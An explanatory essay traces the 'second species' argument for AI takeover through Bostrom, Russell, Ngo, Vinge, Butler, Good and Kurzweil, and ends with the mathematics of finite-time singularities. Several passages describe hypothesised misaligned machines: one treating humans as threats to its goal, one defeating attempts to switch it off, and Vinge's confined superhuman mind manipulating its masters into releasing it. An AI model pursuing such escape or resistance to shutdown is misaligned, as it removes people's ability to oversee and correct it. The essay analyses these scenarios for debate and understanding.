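# The singularity and the argument from human dominance to machine dominance

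## What is the argument from human dominance to machine dominance?

The singularity is a hypothetical future point at which humans cease to be the most intelligent agents on Earth. Much of the concern about it rests on an analogy with human dominance over other animals. Humans control what happens to gorillas, wolves and whales, and they owe this power to their intelligence rather than their strength, since any of these animals would beat an unarmed human in a fight. Machines more intelligent than humans might likewise come to control what happens to humans.

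Writers on AI call this reasoning the "second species argument" or the "gorilla problem". Its best-known version is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made a version of it two decades earlier.

### The terms

The **singularity** here means only that humans stop being the most intelligent. Bostrom dropped the word because it has "many disparate senses". Chess went through a small change of this kind. The best player in the world was a person for centuries, until the years around 1997, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The singularity would be the same change for intelligence in general, though it may have no exact date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), denies that AI will overtake people at any single moment, because abilities do not lie on one scale.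 A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse.

**Intelligence** is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations. Someone who moves to a foreign city without speaking the language, and a year later has a job, a flat and friends there, has shown considerable intelligence. According to Russell, AI researchers settled early on a similar definition, calling a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Neither definition requires consciousness or good sense about which goals are worth having.

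An **agent** is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions. Companies and governments are agents, and so is a cat that wants to come in and tries the door, then the window, then mewing. Russell requires only that an agent perceive and act, so his definition also includes thermostats.

**Dominance** means being able to get one's way when interests conflict, and so to decide what happens to others. For example, a town that wants a car park on a field full of hares can build one, even if nobody involved dislikes hares. Russell defines power in nearly the same way, as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others".

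Bostrom uses **superintelligence** to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A superintelligent colleague would know the law better than the firm's best lawyer, sell better than its best salesman, and repair the boiler faster than the plumber. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat falls well short of superintelligence because it can only play chess. The singularity requires less than superintelligence, because humans would lose first place even if machines were only slightly ahead.

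### The five premises

Versions of the argument differ in wording and in how explicit they are. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans dominate the other species.
2. They do so because of their cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, planning and language.
3. Greater cognitive ability would bring dominance to another kind of agent too.
4. Machines will come to exceed humans in cognitive ability.
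5. Such machines would use the advantage in ways that humans neither want nor can stop.

Conclusion: humans could lose control of their future.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the history of one species. Premise 3 draws a general rule from that history, and without this rule, what happened between humans and gorillas would not support any conclusion about computers. Premise 4 is a prediction about technology, which someone could accept without considering animals.

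If the first four premises are true, machines can get their way against people. That alone is not a disaster, since parents dominate small children, mostly to the children's benefit. The danger comes from premise 5, which says that the machines' aims clash with human ones and that humans cannot correct the machines or switch them off. A person might accept one of these claims and reject the other.

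These premises use the term "cognitive ability", where many authors write "intelligence", to keep premise 3 from being empty. If intelligence is simply the ability to achieve goals, then it is almost true by definition that more intelligent agents get their way more often. As a claim about reasoning, memory and planning, premise 3 has content and could be false, since even a brilliant planner may be in prison and unable to get their way.

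### The main modern statements

Bostrom had published the first half of the argument by 2009. In a short essay that year, also called *Superintelligence*, he attributed humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". He also credited our brains with complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical, economic and scientific advances, so his premise 2 includes what people achieve collectively.

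The 2014 book begins from the same place. A few million years ago, Bostrom writes, our ancestors were swinging through African trees, and some "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" then produced a great leap in cognitive ability. Humans could now think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and build up information over generations far better than any other species. He gives a measure of what followed. In early prehistory the human economy took about a million years to grow enough to feed one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. (He adds that he places little weight on growth curves as evidence about the future.)

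The step to machines is clearest in the summary from the book's publisher, Oxford University Press: if machine brains surpass ours as ours surpass those of other animals, they could become as powerful relative to us as we are to the animals. This is premise 3, stated as a possibility. Bostrom illustrates it with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Premise 4 appears only as a condition, and premise 5 does not appear until later chapters.

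Bostrom's 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, covers all five premises. He compared the brains of Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, and Edward Witten, a leading physicist. He said they are basically the same organ, though Witten's is a little larger and perhaps wired a little differently. Only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, which is too few for evolution to build complicated new machinery. Bostrom inferred that fairly small changes took us from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and he concluded that a further change in what does the thinking could have consequences just as large.

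He supported premise 4 by comparing the physics of brains and computers. A transistor switches billions of times a second, compared with perhaps 200 firings for a neuron, and a computer can fill a warehouse, unlike a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. For premise 5 he gave what he called cartoon examples, such as a machine that turns the whole planet into a computer to solve a hard mathematical problem and treats people as a threat to the calculation.

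Bostrom gave two replies to the objection that people could just switch a superintelligent system off. First, once everyone depends on a system, as with the Internet, it is unclear where the off switch would be. Second, chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off but never did. He mimed choking to show that humans do have an off switch, and said that other species have not been able to use it because humans foresee threats and plan around them, which a superintelligent agent would do much better.

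In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. The economist Edoardo Campanella explains the comparison in the *Taipei Times* (2024). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by pure chance, to the lineage that became human, which eventually left gorillas in a marginal position. Campanella notes that humans would be doing the same thing deliberately, by building more intelligent machines.

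Three years after the book, Russell condensed the argument into one sentence. He wrote that humans have power over the world and other animals because of their intelligence, and that they are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so they will have to find a way to keep power permanently over things much more powerful than they are. He includes premises 1, 2 and 4 but omits premise 3, that superhuman intelligence would make the machines more powerful than people, which the conclusion needs. Russell then argues for premise 5 from the way engineers build AI. They give a machine a fixed objective, but they cannot specify human wishes completely, and a capable enough machine will pursue the faulty objective anyway. The machine doesn't have to become conscious first. He thinks people can avoid the danger by building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore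 defer to them.

The fullest treatment of premise 5 among these statements is Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human thinking. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defends four claims:

- people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
- these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals;
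- the goals will by default be misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what people want;
- such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo says that how far the last claim holds depends on the speed of AI development, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well humans cooperate. He also ranks his confidence in the claims, assuming for each one that the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build the machines, then that misaligned ones would gain control, and then that their goals would be misaligned. He is least confident that they would be agents with large goals. He concedes that his arguments about their goals may rely too heavily on anthropomorphism, which means treating machines as if they were people, though he sees no clear way to avoid it. He writes that human success took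 a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence, so predicting what AGIs will do requires thinking about their motivations too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much shorter version in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). It has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and one conclusion: "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. He says chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. The words "more powerful" cover premises 3 and 4, and he mentions premise 5 in a footnote as something he might add if there were time. He also regrets that the picture of rival species leaves room only for fear, when meeting a new kind of mind could also involve wonder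 and dialogue.

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the argument formally in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. In their version of premise 1, the test of dominance is that human wishes tend to prevail when humans and other animals want the same land. They then state that the arrival of another "species" with superior cognitive abilities will cause humans to lose control over the future, and the future to lose most of its value. This claim is stronger than any in Bostrom's opening or Russell's sentence because it uses "will" instead of "could" and moves from superior ability to the loss of most of the future's value without a premise about what the machines would want. AI Impacts also lists objections, including that human culture may explain human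 dominance more than individual brainpower does.

| Statement | 1. Humans dominate | 2. Through cognition | 3. Same for other agents | 4. Machines will exceed humans | 5. Unwanted and unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, book (2014) | stated | stated | stated as a possibility | "if" | argued in later chapters |
| Bostrom, talk (2015) | stated | stated | stated as a possibility | argued from physics | argued |
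| Ngo (2020) | background | background, plus a drive to survive | part of his last claim | stated | argued in steps |
| Russell (2022) | stated | stated | assumed | stated | argued |
| Carlsmith (2024) | hinted at | hinted at | inside "more powerful" | inside "more powerful" | footnote |
| AI Impacts (2024) | stated | stated | stated | stated | missing |

Premise 3 gets the least argument of its own. The computer scientist Ernest Davis noticed this in a review of Bostrom's book, where he listed as an assumption the idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* quotes his review.

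### What kind of inference it is

On its surface, the argument is an analogy in which machines would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas. Analogies are easy to find, and Bostrom offers another in his fable about sparrows who look for an owl chick to train as their servant. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts that the fable may fit, but also describes other relationships between species, such as mutualism, in which each side provides something of value to the other. The fable doesn't help us decide which comparison is more likely to hold.

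Premise 2 makes the argument more than a fable because it names a cause. If cognitive ability made humans dominant, we can expect it to do the same for another agent unless something interferes. The causal claim also helps us tell which differences between computers and early humans matter. Computers have no teeth and never lived on a savanna, but this is irrelevant if teeth and savannas did not make humans dominant. If the drive to survive that Ngo mentions was part of the cause, however, a machine without it lacks part of what made humans dominant. Another difference is that humans are designing the machines, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Bostrom calls this our one advantage, that "we get to make the first move", and Carlsmith makes the same point about the popular comparison with arriving aliens, since in this case we get to build the aliens.

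The "could" in the conclusion reflects doubt about the premises. If all five were certain, loss of control would be certain too. The chance that all of them hold is a product, in which one judges each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones are true:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

As an illustration, someone who puts every factor at 80 per cent ends up at about 33 per cent, while 95 per cent for each gives about 77. Two people can therefore find each step plausible and still disagree widely about the whole argument. The product also excludes other ways that AI could do great harm. Ngo points out that even if the second species argument fails, people might misuse AI to develop weapons, or AI might concentrate economic power.

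The argument includes no date, and people can accept it without despair. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom said of the timing that "nobody really knows", and called himself fairly optimistic that people could solve the problem of giving machines the right values.

Ngo separates how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, using an example from Russell. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century. Even people who doubted that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, would have every reason to prepare. But Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety work should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 per cent. He thinks a chance that low would probably mean that the concepts behind the argument were confused, and that people would have to clear up the confusion before they could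 usefully work on making AI safer.

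## Where did the word "singularity" come from?

Vernor Vinge first called the arrival of superhuman machines a singularity in print in January 1983. Two mathematicians had applied the word to history in the 1950s with a looser meaning, and people have used it loosely again since the heads of AI companies took it up. The comparison between intelligent machines and a dominant species is older than the name. Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, published it in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

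### The idea before the word

In his letter to the editor *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He finds the same kinds of evidence for descent in machines as in living things. He describes the watch as a small relative of the bulky thirteenth-century clock, and says it may one day drive clocks to extinction. He calls the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe a rudimentary organ, which was once broad and flat so that the pipe could rest on a table without marking it. Butler adds that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals.

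He then asks what creature will succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth", and answers that people are building it themselves. He says that every day they give machines more self-regulating power, which will be to the machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicts that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". This already contains much of the modern argument, which is that intellect gave humans their supremacy, so a mechanical equivalent will give it to machines.

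Butler goes on to describe a future gentler than any in Bostrom. He expects the machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. He also expects them to gain power more by becoming necessary than by outwitting anyone, as more and more men spend their lives tending them. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once. If that is impossible, he says, people are already slaves. Bostrom makes a similar point when he says that nobody knows where the Internet's off switch is. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, since he signed the letter "Cellarius" and reused the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines.

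Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He thought that once machines began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing attributed the takeover to the machines' thinking, whereas Butler had relied more on human dependence on machines. But Turing gave no further argument that better thinking would lead to control, so he assumed premise 3, as Russell did seventy years later.

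### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero. It grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero itself.

Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had also worked on early computers. Ulam recalls a conversation about accelerating technological progress and the changes it brings to how people live. These seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

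That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam does not say which of them chose the word, when they talked or what they thought would happen, and he does not mention intelligent machines. Just before that sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose all interest in science, so the two men may have had a wide range of changes in mind.

Ulam's next page helps a little with the metaphor. He writes that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematician's method of extending a function into new territory. The method cannot carry a function through a singularity. A singularity in history would then be a date past which nobody can extend the pattern of earlier events, however well they know it. (By Ulam's account, von Neumann's own extensions were mixed. He was mostly right about the events leading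 to the Second World War, and wrong in expecting another calamity almost immediately after it.)

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote about machines, which Ulam's sentence does not mention. Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby for many times the price, and a "baby Newton" for only a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at this stage, and thought human scientists might have to take a secondary role. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), dates Good's first description of this process to 1959. In pricing the baby Newton only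 a little above the baby, Good assumed that a small difference in the machinery can make a very large difference in what it achieves. Bostrom's comparison of Kanzi the bonobo with Edward Witten rests on the same idea.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, gives the famous version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

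Good's condition is strange because it relies on the machine to provide the means of controlling it. It could help people only if their machine was already well disposed towards them, and Good did not explain how they would know. He was more afraid of not having such a machine. His paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

He also gave a date, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The miss shows that a professional student of probability who understood the mechanism well could still be wrong about the timing by decades. It is only weak evidence against him as a forecaster, because he claimed no more than better than even odds, and it doesn't show that the machine is impossible. He guessed better about the design. He thought the first such machine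 would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks.

### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*. He then wrote a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website, he calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". It predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a point nobody can see past. Vinge compares this point to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole.

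Vinge had met this problem in his own fiction. He complained that nobody could write a realistic story about interstellar travel, because superhuman minds would arrive long before starships and he couldn't imagine what those minds would do. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world simple enough to describe.

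The full statement came ten years later, at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes both Ulam and Good and argues that each left something out. Vinge thinks von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he writes, and without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He gave the reason most simply in the 2001 interview. A very fast steam engine still does what its designers had in mind, but once something smarter than humans exists, the creative impetus no longer comes from humans, so they cannot know where it will lead.

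Vinge did not require the superhuman intelligence to be a machine. He listed four ways in which it might arise:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between computers and people might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
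- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first route clearly produces a rival to humanity. In the last two, some humans become the superior beings. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch. He wrote that a doctoral student with a good computer could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

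Vinge says he has only analogies for what happens afterwards, and he offers "the rise of humankind". Unlike Butler, he explains why the comparison might hold. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which works by testing each variation in the real world, where the failures die. Humans can test ideas in their heads, for example by imagining whether a branch will bear their weight before climbing onto it. This lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations even faster would move the world as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

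This gives premise 3 a mechanism that is missing from Turing's version and could work in computers as well as in brains. The mechanism supports fast problem-solving better than it supports dominance, because Vinge does not show that whoever solves problems fastest also becomes dominant.

Vinge disagrees with Good about whether people would control the machine. Good had described it as an invention that people would own and use. Vinge answers that it would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Later in the paper he partly concedes that humans have an advantage, one Bostrom would also point to, writing that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the starting conditions.

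But he doubts that people could use that freedom to keep a superhuman machine confined. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and after a few years the prisoner would surely have found some "helpful advice" to give them that would also lead to the prisoner's release. He also doubts that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because strict rules would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour those machines. He expects a ban to fail too, because even governments in deadly fear of the technology would keep developing it to stop someone else from getting it first.

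The prisoner is only a human mind running fast, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which might live through a thousand years of a dog's experience without reaching a single human insight.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a period with four years left as of December 2026. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. If the singularity was not going to happen, Vinge expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because it had become too complicated to design, leaving powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. In comments from 2003, printed with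 the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) under the title *Technological Singularity*, he still thought the dates reasonable. By then he considered the strongest objection to be that people might have all the hardware they needed but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind.

Vinge kept returning to the comparison with animals. In Kevin Kelly's *Wired* interview with him, *Singular Visionary* (1995), Vinge calls the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom "the closest analogy". According to the magazine's subheading, he believed that machines were about to rule people as people have ruled animals. In the interview, he says only that the human era would end and that things beyond that point are unknowable. If they are unknowable, nobody can be sure that machines would rule, so the subheading goes beyond his theory. In his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*,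 he compares the singularity with the printing press, agriculture, fire and the origin of life, and again chooses the rise of humankind as "perhaps" the nearest case. He also explains the name. A singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly. Neither requires anything to become infinite.

*Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay in *Time*, makes a similar comparison. It predicts that a new species, probably made of silicon, will surpass man as man surpassed *Homo erectus*. Based on the history of life, it estimates that this will take about a million years.

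### Kurzweil's merger

The word soon drifted from Vinge's meaning. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains that Singularity will come when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, which is much closer to von Neumann's idea. The printed text credits the concept to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a far larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He relies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, according to which technology improves exponentially and new inventions take over whenever an old one reaches its limits. From this he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The dates are sixteen years apart because he reserves the word "singularity" for the time when machine intelligence far exceeds all human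 brainpower combined. If the singularity means only that humans stop being the most intelligent agents, he in effect forecasts it for 2029 or soon after.

Critics have disputed the curves used to predict when the singularity will arrive. In 2006 Kelly, Vinge's interviewer, argued that the way Kurzweil drew his best-known chart would put the singularity close to the year it was drawn, whatever that year was.

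Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, which changes the argument from human dominance. After the singularity, he writes, there will be "no distinction" between human and machine. Humans would themselves become superhuman, so there would be no second species to fear. Yet the comparison with gorillas would still apply to anyone who was left out of the merger or refused it. Vinge had already warned in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of his paper, that amplifying individual minds "creates a rather sinister elite". He thought a creature designed from scratch might turn out more benign, because humans have millions of years of deadly competition behind them.

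The word also became a brand. The research group founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then called the Singularity Institute, ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private institute that sold courses to executives.

### The word in the AI companies

Vinge and Kurzweil placed the singularity years in the future, but since 2025 people who run AI companies have used the word to describe the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted in January 2025 that the world was "near the singularity; unclear which side". In his June essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. In July 2026 he said "we are now in the singularity", though he described it as one long exponential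 curve without a decisive moment. Elon Musk said the same month that it had arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only "in the foothills".

Altman then moved the date back again. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Tom Sanders reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). This conflicts with his July statement but fits his 2025 essay, because something that has crossed a black hole's event horizon has not yet reached the singularity at the centre. There is no agreed threshold for the singularity, so we cannot tell whether Altman was right in July or in December, or whether Hassabis disagreed with Clark about anything except the word.

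On the same podcast, Altman came close to Vinge's original concern. He said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things we cannot understand may be harder to control. He was "not super-high" in confidence that nothing would go wrong if AI were left to improve itself without limits. But he did not think the limits would have to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too, which is closer to Kurzweil's view.

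### Prophecy and self-interest

Many critics regard the singularity as a religious idea expressed in technical terms. The columnist Alex Beam called it a "Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture" in 2005, and the philosopher John Gray wrote in 2011 that it "echoes apocalyptic myths". The original texts contain plenty of religious language. Butler's machines are free of sin, shame and sorrow. Good thought that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". Vinge ended the magazine version of his paper with a remark by the physicist Freeman Dyson about minds becoming God, and in his 2005 slides he jokingly described the singularity as "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

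The likeness is strongest in Kurzweil, who offers believers an escape from the limits of their bodies. It is weaker in Vinge, who gave a date by which his prediction could prove wrong and listed the signs that would show it had. He did tell Kelly that he dreamed of living for ever, but added that it might resemble many people's idea of Hell, because a human mind that lasted 10,000 years would be like a tape loop. The likeness is also weak in the argument about gorillas, which gives believers nothing pleasant to look forward to.

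A more political complaint, which James O'Sullivan makes in "The Politics of Superintelligence" (*Noema* magazine, December 2025), is that the idea serves the people who promote it. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that appears to be building the most important invention in history will find it easier to raise money and get governments to listen. Even when the company warns about its product, it advertises how powerful the product is.

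Such motives may explain why so many people are talking about the singularity in 2026, but not where the idea came from. Butler was a sheep farmer, and neither Turing nor Good had an AI company to promote. Nor do the motives settle whether the premises are true. A drug company profits if its new drug works, but a trial can test whether it does, and the profits do not change the result. Motives matter more when there is no trial. If Altman says the singularity has begun, and the only evidence is his impression of models that outsiders cannot use, his interest in the matter is a good reason to discount his claim. But the claim that humans dominate other animals through their cognitive abilities does not depend on his word or on Kurzweil's hopes.

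Other critics have questioned the evidence for a singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, citing the domed cities and jet-packs that were predicted in his childhood and never arrived. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, complained in 2006 that Kurzweil treated an exponential trend as if it were a law of physics, though he did not rule out a singularity in the distant future. After ChatGPT and later advances, Hofstadter changed his mind and came to expect dramatic change soon.

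## What exactly is supposed to happen at the singularity?

People use the word "singularity" for at least four different events:

- a quantity such as population or economic output grows to infinity by a definite date (a finite-time singularity);
- the future becomes impossible to predict beyond some point (an event horizon);
- machines improve themselves, or one another, in a rapid runaway (an intelligence explosion);
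- humans cease to be the most intelligent agents on Earth, which is what the word means here.

The argument from human dominance depends only on the last of these. Humans overtook the other apes over millions of years, without any quantity becoming infinite.

### How the meanings come apart

In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), an essay for the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three ideas that he complained people were mashing into "Singularity paste". Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Event Horizon, Vinge's school, holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind, because every advance until now has come from human brains. Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky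 himself, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop.

Each school also makes a stronger claim. Accelerating Change holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to date inventions in advance. Event Horizon holds that nobody can predict anything after smarter minds arrive, since anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue. Intelligence Explosion holds that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to 0.9 others on average, the process would die out after about ten improvements, including the first. If each led to 1.1, the process would continue until it reached a physical limit. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops that need only better software, those that also need better chip designs,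 and those that need more chip factories as well.

Yudkowsky thinks the modest claims support one another and the strong ones conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, well past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future stays predictable and that those machines will not speed up the trend.

The computer scientist Amnon Eden, who edited a volume of essays by supporters and critics of the singularity hypothesis, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of the singularity combine acceleration, a discontinuity in history and superintelligence. An earlier definition by Eden and colleagues, which the philosopher David Thorstad adopts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, requires only that some quantity's accelerating growth lead to a discontinuity. Eden and his colleagues left out superintelligence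 because they took it to be implied.

These definitions combine claims that people tend to believe together, but someone can accept some and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the new minds would matter no more than earlier complex systems did when they emerged.

Each of the four events is easy to imagine without the others. If the human population doubled at ever shorter intervals, there would be explosive growth without any intelligent machines. In 1518 nobody in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, could have predicted the state of the city in 1522, after the Spanish conquest, but nothing had grown explosively and nobody had become more intelligent. An intelligence explosion might take machines from the level of a mouse to that of a dog in a week and then reach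 the limits of their hardware while they were still well below human level.

Machines could also overtake humans without any of these things. Engineers might improve machines by one per cent a year for two centuries and publish an accurate forecast of when the machines would surpass people. Even machines that had not changed for decades could end up ahead if a disease damaged every human brain.

The speed of the change doesn't affect whether humans have lost first place, but it still matters for premise 5, because a slow overtaking would give people more time to respond.

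The strong event-horizon claim would damage the argument from human dominance, because if nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody can predict that those minds would dominate it. But the claim is too strong. A club player facing Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee a superior machine's methods and still expect it to achieve its goals.

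### When growth reaches infinity

A finite-time singularity requires a particular kind of growth. Let x be the quantity that grows and t be time. One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k x^(1+p)

The left side is how fast x is growing. On the right, k is a positive constant, and p sets how growth depends on the size of x. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k x^p.

When p = 0, the growth rate is k, however large x becomes. A savings account that pays 1 per cent a year grows this way, doubling about every 70 years. Starting from x₀, the solution is x = x₀e^(kt). This is exponential growth, so x eventually becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

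When p is negative, the growth rate falls as x gets larger. With p = −1 the equation becomes dx/dt = k, which describes the savings of someone who puts the same sum under the mattress every month. The savings keep growing, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

When p is positive, the growth rate rises with size. Imagine a bank that pays 1 per cent on a balance of £100, 2 per cent on £200 and 4 per cent on £400, so that p = 1. If it adds the interest continuously, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third twelve and a half. All the later doublings, however many there are, fit into the time that remains before year 100. The balance therefore passes every finite sum within a century. For any positive p, the solution is

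x = (x₀^(−p) − pkt)^(−1/p)

The expression in brackets shrinks to zero when t = 1/(p k x₀^p), and x becomes infinite. Since k x₀^p is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of p and the current growth rate. For the bank, that is 1/(1 × 0.01), or 100 years. After the critical date, the equation has no solution. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) treats this as the essential difference from exponential growth, which continues forever.

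An exponential curve therefore never has a singularity of this kind, however steep it looks on a chart. This applies to Kurzweil's exponential trends and to the "one long exponential" that Altman called the singularity in July 2026.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, applied this equation to people in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The Illinois group argued that humans might be different because they can communicate. They form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. The group collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

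N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation, p is about 1.01. The formula gives an infinite population at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026, give or take five and a half years. In Alice Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published when the paper came out, von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people. He wanted to draw attention to population growth.

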